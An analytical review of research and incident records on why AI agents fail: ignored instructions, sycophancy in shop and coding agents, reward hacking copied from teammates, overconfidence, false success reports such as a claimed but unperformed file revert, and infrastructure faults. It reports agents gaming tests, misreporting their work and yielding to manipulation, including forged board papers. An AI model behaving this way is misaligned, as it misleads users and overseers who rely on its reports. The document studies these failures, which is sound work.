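Constraint violations make up 38.33% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' logs, but Wang and colleagues classify only 8 of the 199 incidents in their catalogue (4%) as disregard of instructions. Part of the gap comes from attacks. Of the catalogue's 67 incidents with coding agents, 31 began with untrusted text or a malicious component. The other 36 are more comparable with the logs, and 6 of them (17%) count as disregard of instructions.

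Severity might explain the rest, because minor violations rarely reach a catalogue of incidents. The logs contain about 6,200 violations. Many were minor, such as asking for confirmation after the programmer had said not to, and at most about one in 560 did damage that was hard to reverse.

But severity can't be the main reason, because broken constraints appear in 40% of the GitHub incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, most of which were severe. Each of those incidents could have several labels, while the catalogue allows only one root cause per incident. That limit probably explains most of the remaining gap.

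The 38% measures how often a programmer's complaint involved a broken rule, while the 4% measures how often disregard of a rule was the single best explanation of a reported incident. For ranking causes of severe breakdowns, the 38% is too high. The 4% is probably too low, because some of the incidents under "wrong target" and "unchecked authority" also involved a broken rule. The figure of 7 in 72 for incidents with real harm is probably too low for the same reason.

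### Neglect as a leftover category

The leading cause in the coding logs is a residual category. Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to use it only when an agent broke a clear instruction and the reason was not ambiguity, lost context, overreach or default habit. The cases in it could therefore be unexplained failures with nothing else in common.

This objection is partly right. Tang and colleagues report direct evidence in the log for 94% of these labels, but a log can directly show only that a programmer stated a rule and the agent broke it. It can't rule out other mechanisms. The category probably includes some rules that stood in the way of the goal and some that the agent didn't recognize as relevant.

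But GPT-5.4 was told to use the label "cannot determine" rather than speculate, so the category doesn't contain everything the model couldn't explain. Labeling errors could erase the category's lead over underspecified instructions only if 29% of its labels were wrong and all of those cases were really underspecified instructions.

Tang and colleagues also found that constraint violations occurred in the same session as faulty code or a wrong diagnosis about 25–30% less often than chance would predict. They take this as a sign that following rules and writing correct code are distinct abilities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because violations are more common in terminal sessions and faulty code is more common in editor sessions. Combining the two kinds of session would make the problems seem to occur together less often than chance would predict, even if they were unrelated within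 each kind.

The reminder test gives more direct evidence of neglect. In the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues cut and repeated, restating the rule in the user's message at least halved the harm in 32 (15%), while a neutral note of the same length did not. In those 32 sessions, the existing rule had too little influence on the model, which is close to the strict definition of neglect. Other factors contributed to more sessions than neglect did. Removing the task's request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, worked in 63 sessions, and 53 involved a hazard that the agent had apparently never seen. Some sessions had several causes.

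The effect of reminders varied widely between models. Restating the rule worked in 13 of 34 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but in none of 49 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 22 of those 49 sessions, the last tool output contained a warning about the hazard and the model still took the harmful step, so making the rule more prominent would probably not have been enough.

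## Sycophancy

A sycophantic refund agent may apply a shop's rules correctly until a customer persuades it not to. The same tendency could lead an agent to build a plan on a user's false premise, drop a correct plan when the user objects, or approve another agent's bad work. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* adds that a sycophantic agent might pass on only the tool results that fit the user's view. Users would find this especially hard to notice because they wouldn't see the other results.

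### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

After pretraining, companies usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write replies that score highly on a set of reward signals. Some of these signals reflect which replies people like, and people often like replies that agree with them. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits this explanation of sycophancy to several earlier papers, including *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

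The weight given to each training signal strongly affects whether a model learns to be sycophantic. Suppose a customer insists that her $54.04 bottle cost $84. Expert graders give a reply that corrects her 0.8 and a reply that agrees with her 0.5, while customers give the same replies 0.4 and 0.9. Training favors the correction if only the experts' scores count, but favors the agreement once customers' ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total score.

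Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, when an update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

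Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off before its release. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the shift came from the ratings. A model that flatters people in conversation also won't necessarily pay them money they aren't owed when it acts as an agent.

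### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, tested an agent called Claudius in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius ran a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers over Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits", so giving in to customers worked against the task.

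In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and got some items for free, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests.

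Sycophancy doesn't explain all of the shop's losses. The largest came when Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, then bought a lot of them to sell for less than they had cost. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why it failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, since accepting would have pleased the customer.

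The second phase added newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as CEO and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives the CEO little credit for the improvement. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Better prompts also reduced the discounts, and the staff had begun to tire of asking, so the 80% drop can't be attributed to any one change.

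Nearly 70 journalists at the Wall Street Journal then tried to break the shop. Claudius ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to the newspaper's account as republished by To Vima. The table combines the journalists' successful attempts with those of Anthropic's staff.

| What customers obtained | How they got it | Fit with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes and free items | Asking repeatedly | Good |
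| A PlayStation 5, which the newspaper later returned | Arguing that it would be good marketing | Fairly good |
| Tungsten cubes below cost | Ordering them from an agent that hadn't checked the cost | Partial |
| All prices cut to zero | Citing a made-up company rule | Weak |
| Free goods again, under the new CEO | Forging board papers that suspended the CEO's powers | Weak |

The last two are closer to fraud, since a shopkeeper with no wish to please anyone could also fall for forged papers they couldn't check. Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation, that Claudius's context window had filled up and it had lost track of its goals and rules. Presenting the same papers at the start of a fresh conversation would help separate these explanations.

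Newer agents may be harder to trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to manipulate Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. It failed mainly when dozens of requests arrived at once, losing track of several orders and recording purchases it hadn't made. The head of Andon Labs told Fortune that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

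### Bad advice and false accusations

Project Vend had no control group. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) points out that most tests of sycophancy had used single questions. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead test it in agents under controlled conditions.

In XYEval, Wu and colleagues added a plausible but wrong user suggestion to existing benchmark tasks. For example, the user might name the wrong file as the location of a bug. The task and the scoring stayed the same, so any drop in the score measures the effect of the suggestion. They tested five models on tasks from six benchmarks.

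| Model | τ²-bench score, without and with the bad suggestion | Terminal-Bench score, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 → 67.2 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 → 65.8 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 → 53.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 |

Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro exactly which suggestion to distrust removed nearly all of its losses on both benchmarks, which confirms that the suggestion caused them. It's less clear that the agents were trying to please anyone. When they wrongly complied, they accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it in 54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, and appealed to the user's authority in at most 10%. They might have trusted the same bad advice in a file, but the experiment doesn't test this.

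The customer-service tasks in τ²-bench give better evidence of sycophancy. In 92.1% of runs, the agent identified the flaw in the customer's suggestion, or the policy against it, in its private reasoning. But in 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on which of three Gemini models it used, the agent never told the customer. Coding agents have some protection that refund agents usually lack, because they can run tests that expose bad advice. Even when told to always follow the wrong suggestion, coding agents solved 50% to 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

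*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tests whether agents abandon correct work when someone falsely blames it for a later problem. In each of its 365 tasks, the workspace contains evidence that supports the work, but the agent can't get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed but removed the certificate, which cut off secure access to the site.

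The 14 models damaged correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Claude Opus 5 damaged it in about 20% of runs, and in over half of those runs it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct. Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than other kinds of pressure, as one would expect if the agents were deferring to people.

However, every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored them all would never damage any work. A low damage rate could therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the work and cited evidence for doing so in about 86% of runs, which suggests judgment, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would accept a justified accusation. Under a rule that required new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work, two of the models damaged work in 13% of runs, down from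 42%. A shop could adopt a similar rule for customers who dispute a price.

A user may also influence an agent's later conversations through its memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents rely too much on what they remember about a user, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Among agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted".

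The agents might have been siding with the teammate (sycophancy), doing what others did (conformity), or inferring that the cheat was allowed. Vaid varied the setup in ways that help separate these explanations.

| Change | Agents that cheated without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence explains that code which passes the visible tests is accepted (no cheat in view) | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| The cheater recommends the cheat in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 53 of 84 |
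| An honest teammate warns against it in the chat | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| The accepted cheat appears as the agent's own earlier attempt, not a teammate's | 84 of 84 | 72 of 84 |
| A note adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

The cheater's recommendation had no effect on the agents, although it should have made them cheat more if they were trying to please the cheater. Conformity can explain only a small part of the result, since 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat they believed was their own work. The effects of the acceptance sentence and the audit suggest that many agents inferred what was allowed from what the system accepted.

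Permission can't be the whole explanation either, because 68% still cheated after the audit note, which also mentioned a penalty. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents a working method when every honest attempt fails. The 94% is therefore poor evidence of sycophancy and more like the cases where agents break a rule that blocks their goal. The cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

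In Vaid's experiments, a reviewer agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the workers, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So agents that share a model don't always approve each other's bad work the way Seymour Cash often did. One likely reason is that a cheat is easy to recognize in code, while a discount request requires judging how generous to be.

### Why field records show so little sycophancy

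Records based on complaints, such as Tang and colleagues' coding logs, miss most sycophancy because few people object to agreement. Users' approval of GPT-4o's sycophantic update even counted in favor of releasing it. A programmer may complain later, when a bad idea that the agent endorsed fails, but by then the visible problem is faulty code or a wrong diagnosis, and an annotator will probably label it as one of those.

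Wang and colleagues' catalogue of agent incidents doesn't depend on complaints in the same way, but it lists manipulation (someone persuading the agent in conversation) as the root cause of only 1 of its 199 incidents. Sycophancy wasn't one of the nine causes the labelers could choose. If a user wrongly insisted that a live database was a copy and the agent deleted it, the incident would probably count as "wrong target". Wang and colleagues also rebuilt two incidents that involved manipulation, and none of the five current models they tested repeated the harm. That result is reassuring, but it covers only about 30 sessions, so the true rate of harm in those situations could still be as high as 11%.

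The records therefore contain little evidence of harm from sycophancy, but they would look much the same if the harm were considerable. Showing that the harm is small would require knowing how often users give agents bad advice or make false claims, but the experiments measure only what happens after they do.

Sycophancy's share of failures depends heavily on the missing number, which is how often customers make bad suggestions. In XYEval, a bad suggestion lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on τ²-bench by 10 percentage points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by about 32. If 5% of customers made such suggestions, these would account for about 4% of Opus 4.8's failures and 10% of Gemini's. If half of them did, the shares would be about 32% and 52%. That frequency may also rise, because customers who discover that pushing works are likely to push more often, as the journalists did. A shop could estimate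 its own losses by checking a random sample of refunds, including those that left the customer satisfied, against its order records.

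## Overconfidence and false reports of success

A refund agent can misjudge its own work even when no customer is pressuring it. Suppose the payment tool returns "pending" and the payment later fails. The agent may have overestimated the chance that the payment would go through, and it may have stopped without checking the final status. It may also have told the customer that her $54.04 had been paid.

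The three problems that people tend to call overconfidence can occur separately. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success can still stop early if its instructions don't require a check. An agent can also check its work badly, as in DeployBench, where agents usually tested their installations before wrongly reporting success. A model can also write "all done" without having estimated its chances. The problems also need different fixes, because better estimates won't help an agent that never acts on them.

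### Calibration error and discrimination

Suppose an agent processes ten refunds and rates its chance of success after each one.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 30 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Here it is 20 percentage points.

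Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher rating in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so discrimination is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

If the agent subtracted 20 points from every rating, its calibration error would fall to 0.10, but its discrimination would still be 0.71 because the order of the ratings wouldn't change. A shop with time to check only five refunds would choose the same five either way and catch three of the four failures.

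### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues measured both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark. A second agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the tasks, made the estimates. It could read the project's files but couldn't run code or tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
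| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The widely quoted comparison of 77% predicted success with 22% actual success uses Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after the task. Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident three quarters of the way through, but its doubt was almost useless for predicting failure, because confidence fell by about the same amount during runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

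Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. Discrimination was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the task and between 0.51 and 0.58 afterwards. All three models did slightly worse after seeing the code, though the differences are too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks. One possible reason is that plausible code makes the models more confident. For example, an agent asked to add a dark mode setting to a web browser first estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a setting. Its code failed, but after reading it, the agent raised its estimate to 82%.

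Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimates of success by 12 to 15 percentage points. One change that was supposed to add a field to search results failed. The agent had given it an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but 25% in a bug-hunting review, where it noticed that a later step would still leave the field out.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the improvement came from lowering estimates almost equally on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), much like the 20-point subtraction in the refund example. Bug-hunting made the model more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures than on successes, as they should after a useful review, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

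The size of these gaps depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that always estimates a 75% chance of success looks overconfident on a benchmark where it succeeds 25% of the time, but calibrated on one where it succeeds 75% of the time. An agent that can run tests might judge its work better than these read-only reviewers did.

### Confidence halfway through a search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Halfway through a run, the agents' mean confidence was 77.05%, but their success rate was 30.77%. The experiment covered five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

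This comparison is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. In the main prompt, each agent had to estimate how likely its next step was to find relevant information, not how likely it was to answer the question correctly. An agent can reasonably expect a useful search result in a run that eventually fails. The 30.77% also can't be the average success rate for all the runs, because each of the five models averaged between 38% and 62%. It must describe a harder subset, which the paper doesn't specify.

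The results on discrimination are more reliable, because Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with prompts that did ask about the final answer and found the same pattern. Average discrimination was at most 0.60 halfway through a run but reached 0.85 at the end, probably because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, so confidence in the current line of search indicated little about the final answer.

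A final discrimination of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found. The difference between searching and coding doesn't fully explain the gap, because three of the open-weight models scored between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end of command-line tasks. The gap may be partly due to these agents rating their own runs. The mix of tasks could also explain it, since successes are easier to separate from failures when some tasks are trivial and others nearly impossible.

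*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Training a small model to match its confidence to the final outcome cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could often predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company needs the first ability to decide which jobs to give an agent, and both to decide which finished jobs to check.

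### Better calibration without better discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated, but that discrimination had improved on only one of two benchmarks. Their study also included Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can be well calibrated on one benchmark and far too confident on a harder one.

Part of the improvement in calibration may come from higher success rates rather than better self-assessment. Suppose every model reports 85% confidence on every task. A model that succeeds half the time has a calibration error of 0.35, and a newer one that succeeds 80% of the time has an error of 0.05. Discrimination is 0.5 for both, because their confidence never varies. This would explain why calibration and discrimination have diverged, though Rabanser and colleagues didn't test it. Errors in answer keys also affect measured calibration,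 because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Removing τ-bench's faulty tasks improved calibration noticeably.

Models' internal activity may also contain more information about their chances of success than their outputs show. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that internal activity predicted success better than visible outputs did in all nine combinations of model and task environment.

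### False reports in coding sessions

A false report affects users more directly than a wrong estimate, because they read reports and rarely ask for probabilities. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies reports from real coding sessions and counts a report as unfaithful if the agent makes a claim about its own work that is false or unsupported by its records.

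To sort these claims by type, they started with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labeled as misreporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, and checked each claim against the session's records. This left 339 claims that they could classify, some under more than one type.

| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
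| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming silent audio on one component without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old version |

Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) were wrong about what the agent had done or when. In most cases, the agent had done real work and then overstated what it had achieved. For example, the agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Most of these reports look more like bad inferences than invented work. But the sample is missing claims that users never noticed or that agents never admitted.

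To estimate the overall rate, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample and annotated 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%), and two or more in 100. This rate includes claims to which no user objected, so it measures something different from the 22.58% of breakdowns that involved misreporting in Tang and colleagues' logs. It also doesn't account for severity, so a wrong number of to-do items has the same weight as a false claim that a security fix is live.

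When users did catch a false claim, it usually caused little extra work. The typical case took three more user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time, although a few much longer cases raised the average to nearly 13 minutes. In these sessions, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures exclude the effects of false claims that nobody caught.

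Software can find many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. The detector's results may be somewhat inflated, because the same team designed it and labeled the test data.

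### False success on benchmarks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which Yang and colleagues cite, compares agents' reports with the state of a database. It covers 9,876 customer service runs on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of those failures (36%). The share was 45% for airline tasks and about 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check some things for itself, such as whether a phone has a connection. That could explain the low rate, because an agent can't easily close a case while the customer still has no signal. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since only one set of tasks works this way and it differs from the others in many ways.

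The method can also mislabel runs, because it identifies false success by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully". If an agent issued a refund for the wrong amount and reported it as successful, the run would fail and be labeled a false success, even though the refund had happened. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of the 200 runs they checked, so the method is good enough for a rough estimate.

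The rate on a second benchmark, AppWorld, was much higher, at 75.8%, but this figure is of little use for judging current agents. The models were from the GPT-4o era, and the analysis covers only two agent designs and only failures in which the agent recorded whether it had succeeded. The τ²-bench rates ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen often reasoned at length about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

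Advani found that language models were poor at detecting false success, even with the full task specification. The best of them scored 0.64 on discrimination, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. The language models seemed to judge runs successful when the closing message was confident. Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses a newer model and checks each claim against the records, suggests that this limitation isn't permanent.

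Some agents rarely misreport. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model coding tasks with contradictory tests that it couldn't pass honestly. The model never hid a failure in 36 runs. In nine runs it changed a test and declared the task done, which looks like cheating in the log, but its report admitted the change every time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checked final messages against command logs for faults such as claiming that tests passed when the agent had run none. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had such faults in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the other agents had none.

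Training can probably reduce false reports a great deal. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's own safety report, which puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often lies when a system prompt instructs it to.

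### The false revert

In the GitHub incident mentioned earlier, which Al Hasan and Biswas collected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file against instructions, which stopped a web service from starting, and then claimed to have undone the change. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a comparison with the saved version showed no changes, but the file was still modified.

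The live system crashed for a separate reason, a software library that the agent hadn't tested on the hosting platform. The agent declared the work complete and pushed the code before the developer had verified it.

| Change | Failure to start | Crash of the live system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the configuration file alone | Avoided | Still happens |
| The agent admits that the file is still modified | Still happens, but probably ends sooner | Still happens |
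| The agent tests the library on the hosting platform | Still happens | Avoided |

By the counterfactual test, the false report of a revert caused neither failure. It prolonged the first one by leading the developer to look for the problem elsewhere. The developer reported losing several hours in total, but we can't tell how many were due to the false report.

The agent may really have run the comparison. The usual command for it, git diff, normally shows only changes not yet committed to the project's history. If the agent had already committed the modified file, the command would have shown no changes even though the modification was still there. The agent would then have used a real result as proof of something it didn't prove, as in most of Yang and colleagues' cases. This is only a possibility, because the bug report doesn't include the full log.

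### Hiding errors and starting them

The false revert fits the general pattern, in which something else causes the error and the agent's report hides it. The number of hidden failures is the number of failures times the share that the agent reports as successes. Suppose one agent fails 10% of refunds and misreports 13% of those failures, while another fails 5% and misreports 79%. The failure rates are made up, but the misreporting shares are the lowest and highest that Advani found on τ²-bench. In 1,000 refunds, the first agent hides 13 failures and the second hides about 40. A shop that compared only success rates would choose the second agent, although it would leave about three times as many customers waiting for refunds that won't arrive.

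A false report can also be the harm itself, even when it hides no earlier mistake. Forkast, citing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, describes an agent that edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't. Anyone who relied on the draft would wrongly believe the equation had been checked. The same applies whenever the agent's product is information, such as an audit or a message promising a refund to a customer who will spend the money she expects.

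A false report of success can also cause new errors later in a longer job, because the next agent may have no other account of what happened. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents that add features to the same program in stages. After a failed stage, agents failed to notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of the following stages. This shows that agents can't be relied on to discover that the work they inherit is broken, though it doesn't show that false reports caused them to miss the errors.

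An agent that overestimates its chance of success can also cause an error by acting before it checks. An agent that is 95% sure of an order number may pay immediately, while one that is 60% sure may look it up first. Acting without enough information was a cause in about 11% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' logs. Overconfidence probably explains some of these, but others may reflect a habit of acting quickly. An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the agent's confidence and counting how often it checks, but the calibration studies measure only agents' estimates of their chance of success.

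So a false report usually hides an error already made in the same run, and causes a new one only when a person or agent acts on it. The evidence that overconfidence causes errors is weaker, because these studies don't show how often a better estimate would have changed what the agent did.

### Whether tests and logs make reports unimportant

A skeptic could object that nobody should rely on an agent's word. A programmer can run the tests and read the log, and looking at the configuration file would have exposed the false revert in seconds. If people always made these checks, false reports would do very little harm.

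This is right when an independent check covers what the agent claimed, but many checks don't. The 225 passing tests were real, but they couldn't detect that the agent had sent the code to the wrong place. Tests that agents write for themselves are even weaker. In *FeatureArc*, work that passed the agent's own final tests passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for work that failed the agent's tests. An agent that stops when its own tests pass has therefore learned little about whether its work is correct.

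People also use the agent's report to decide which logs to read. OpenAI advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 on long coding runs, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* doubts that inexperienced users would notice a problem before the damage was done. Reading every log would remove much of the reason for using an agent. A customer asking for a refund can't check the agent's report at all, because she can't see the shop's database.

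The shop can see it, though, so its software could hold back any message about a completed refund until the database shows the payment. The agent might still be just as overconfident about a pending payment, but the customer would not receive the false confirmation.

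## Permissions, tools and infrastructure

Some engineers think most breakdowns come from the system around the model, in which case a ranking of the five factors would miss the main cause. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that such deletions "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Madden wrote the article for Prisma, as part of a series about a new Prisma product. Prisma also makes the tool that an agent used to wipe a live database in July.

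This explanation contains two separate claims. The first is that tools and infrastructure often break whatever the model does. The main evidence for this is bug reports. The second is that loose permissions and badly designed tools turn the model's mistakes into disasters. The evidence for this is mostly a few well-documented cases.

### Failures that start outside the model

Li and colleagues searched GitHub for problems with agent software, mostly up to May 2025, and found 1,196 failure episodes in 229 projects. They attributed 51.7% to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions, such as a payment service that was down, and 0.8% to a mixture of the two.

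They also collected 397 failures from research papers, where the pattern is very different.

| Failure type | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or service failed | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misused a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| The input had the wrong format | 5.4% | 0% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent planned badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

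Planning failures are about three times as common as external tool failures in the papers, but on GitHub external tool failures are nearly 40 times as common as planning failures. Li and colleagues warn that neither set of percentages shows how common these failures are in deployment. A broken connection produces an error message that a programmer can paste into a bug report, while a bad plan may leave nothing to report. Researchers probably have the opposite bias, favoring planning failures because they are more interesting to write about than outages.

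The nearly even split between agent and outside conditions also depends on the labeling rules. Each episode gets one primary source, and the "mixed" label is only for cases where both sides clearly contributed or the evidence favors neither. If failures often need several causes, as the $2,400 Azure bill did, the 0.8% of episodes labeled mixed is much too low. The study also didn't grade severity. A failed call that stops the agent usually does little harm, so these figures are evidence that outside faults start many failures, but not that they start many severe ones.

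*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 385 faults from 40 agent projects. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the data one part of the system produced and the format another part expected. The next, at 21.9%, was a change in software the project relied on. But the sample consists of closed bug reports and accepted code changes. Failures caused by a model's poor judgment were unlikely to be included, because programmers can't usually fix them by changing a few lines of code.

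The model can also cause a format mismatch, for example by writing "$54.04 to her card" where the refund tool expects a number, so some of these faults could equally count as model faults.

There is better evidence that infrastructure can break an agent that has made no mistake. Companies usually run agents in containers, software packages that the hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. But an agent may need to keep the history of a conversation, or its place in a task while it waits days for a manager's approval. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built on LangGraph, a popular framework. Of the 265 that had to keep such information, 37.4% would lose it if the program restarted and 41.5% would lose it if the platform replaced the container.

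Mastouri and colleagues then deliberately restarted, replaced or otherwise disrupted 12 of the systems. Of the 16 problems they had predicted from the code, 14 occurred, and all seven safeguards they had expected to work did. Because they caused the disruptions themselves, their results are much stronger evidence of cause than a count of bug reports. If a refund agent lost its memory of a customer this way, anyone reading the transcript would probably blame the model.

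Restarts can also repeat an action. If the platform stops a refund agent after the agent sends a payment but before it saves that step, the agent may resume from an earlier step and pay again. The repeat does no harm if the payment tool recognizes the duplicate. Mastouri and colleagues identified 87 systems that take actions in the outside world and resume or retry them.

### Warnings that never reached a person

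Infrastructure faults can go unnoticed, as they did in the personal assistant that Wu runs. Wu sorted the assistant's 22 silent failures into five classes.

| Class | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A monitoring script's own alarm didn't work on the Mac that ran the system |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without it for five days |
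| Lost or diluted error | 5 | "Bad Gateway" replaced the real message, that a quota had run out |
| Fabrication | 4 | The model read an old system alert in the chat and told the user to change the Mac's security settings |
| Skipped step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

In these 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 times when an error signal existed but didn't reach a person in a usable form. The quota message is typical. One program wrapped it in a general error, the next read only the general error, and a third shortened that to a code. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the final warning gave Wu no information about what to fix.

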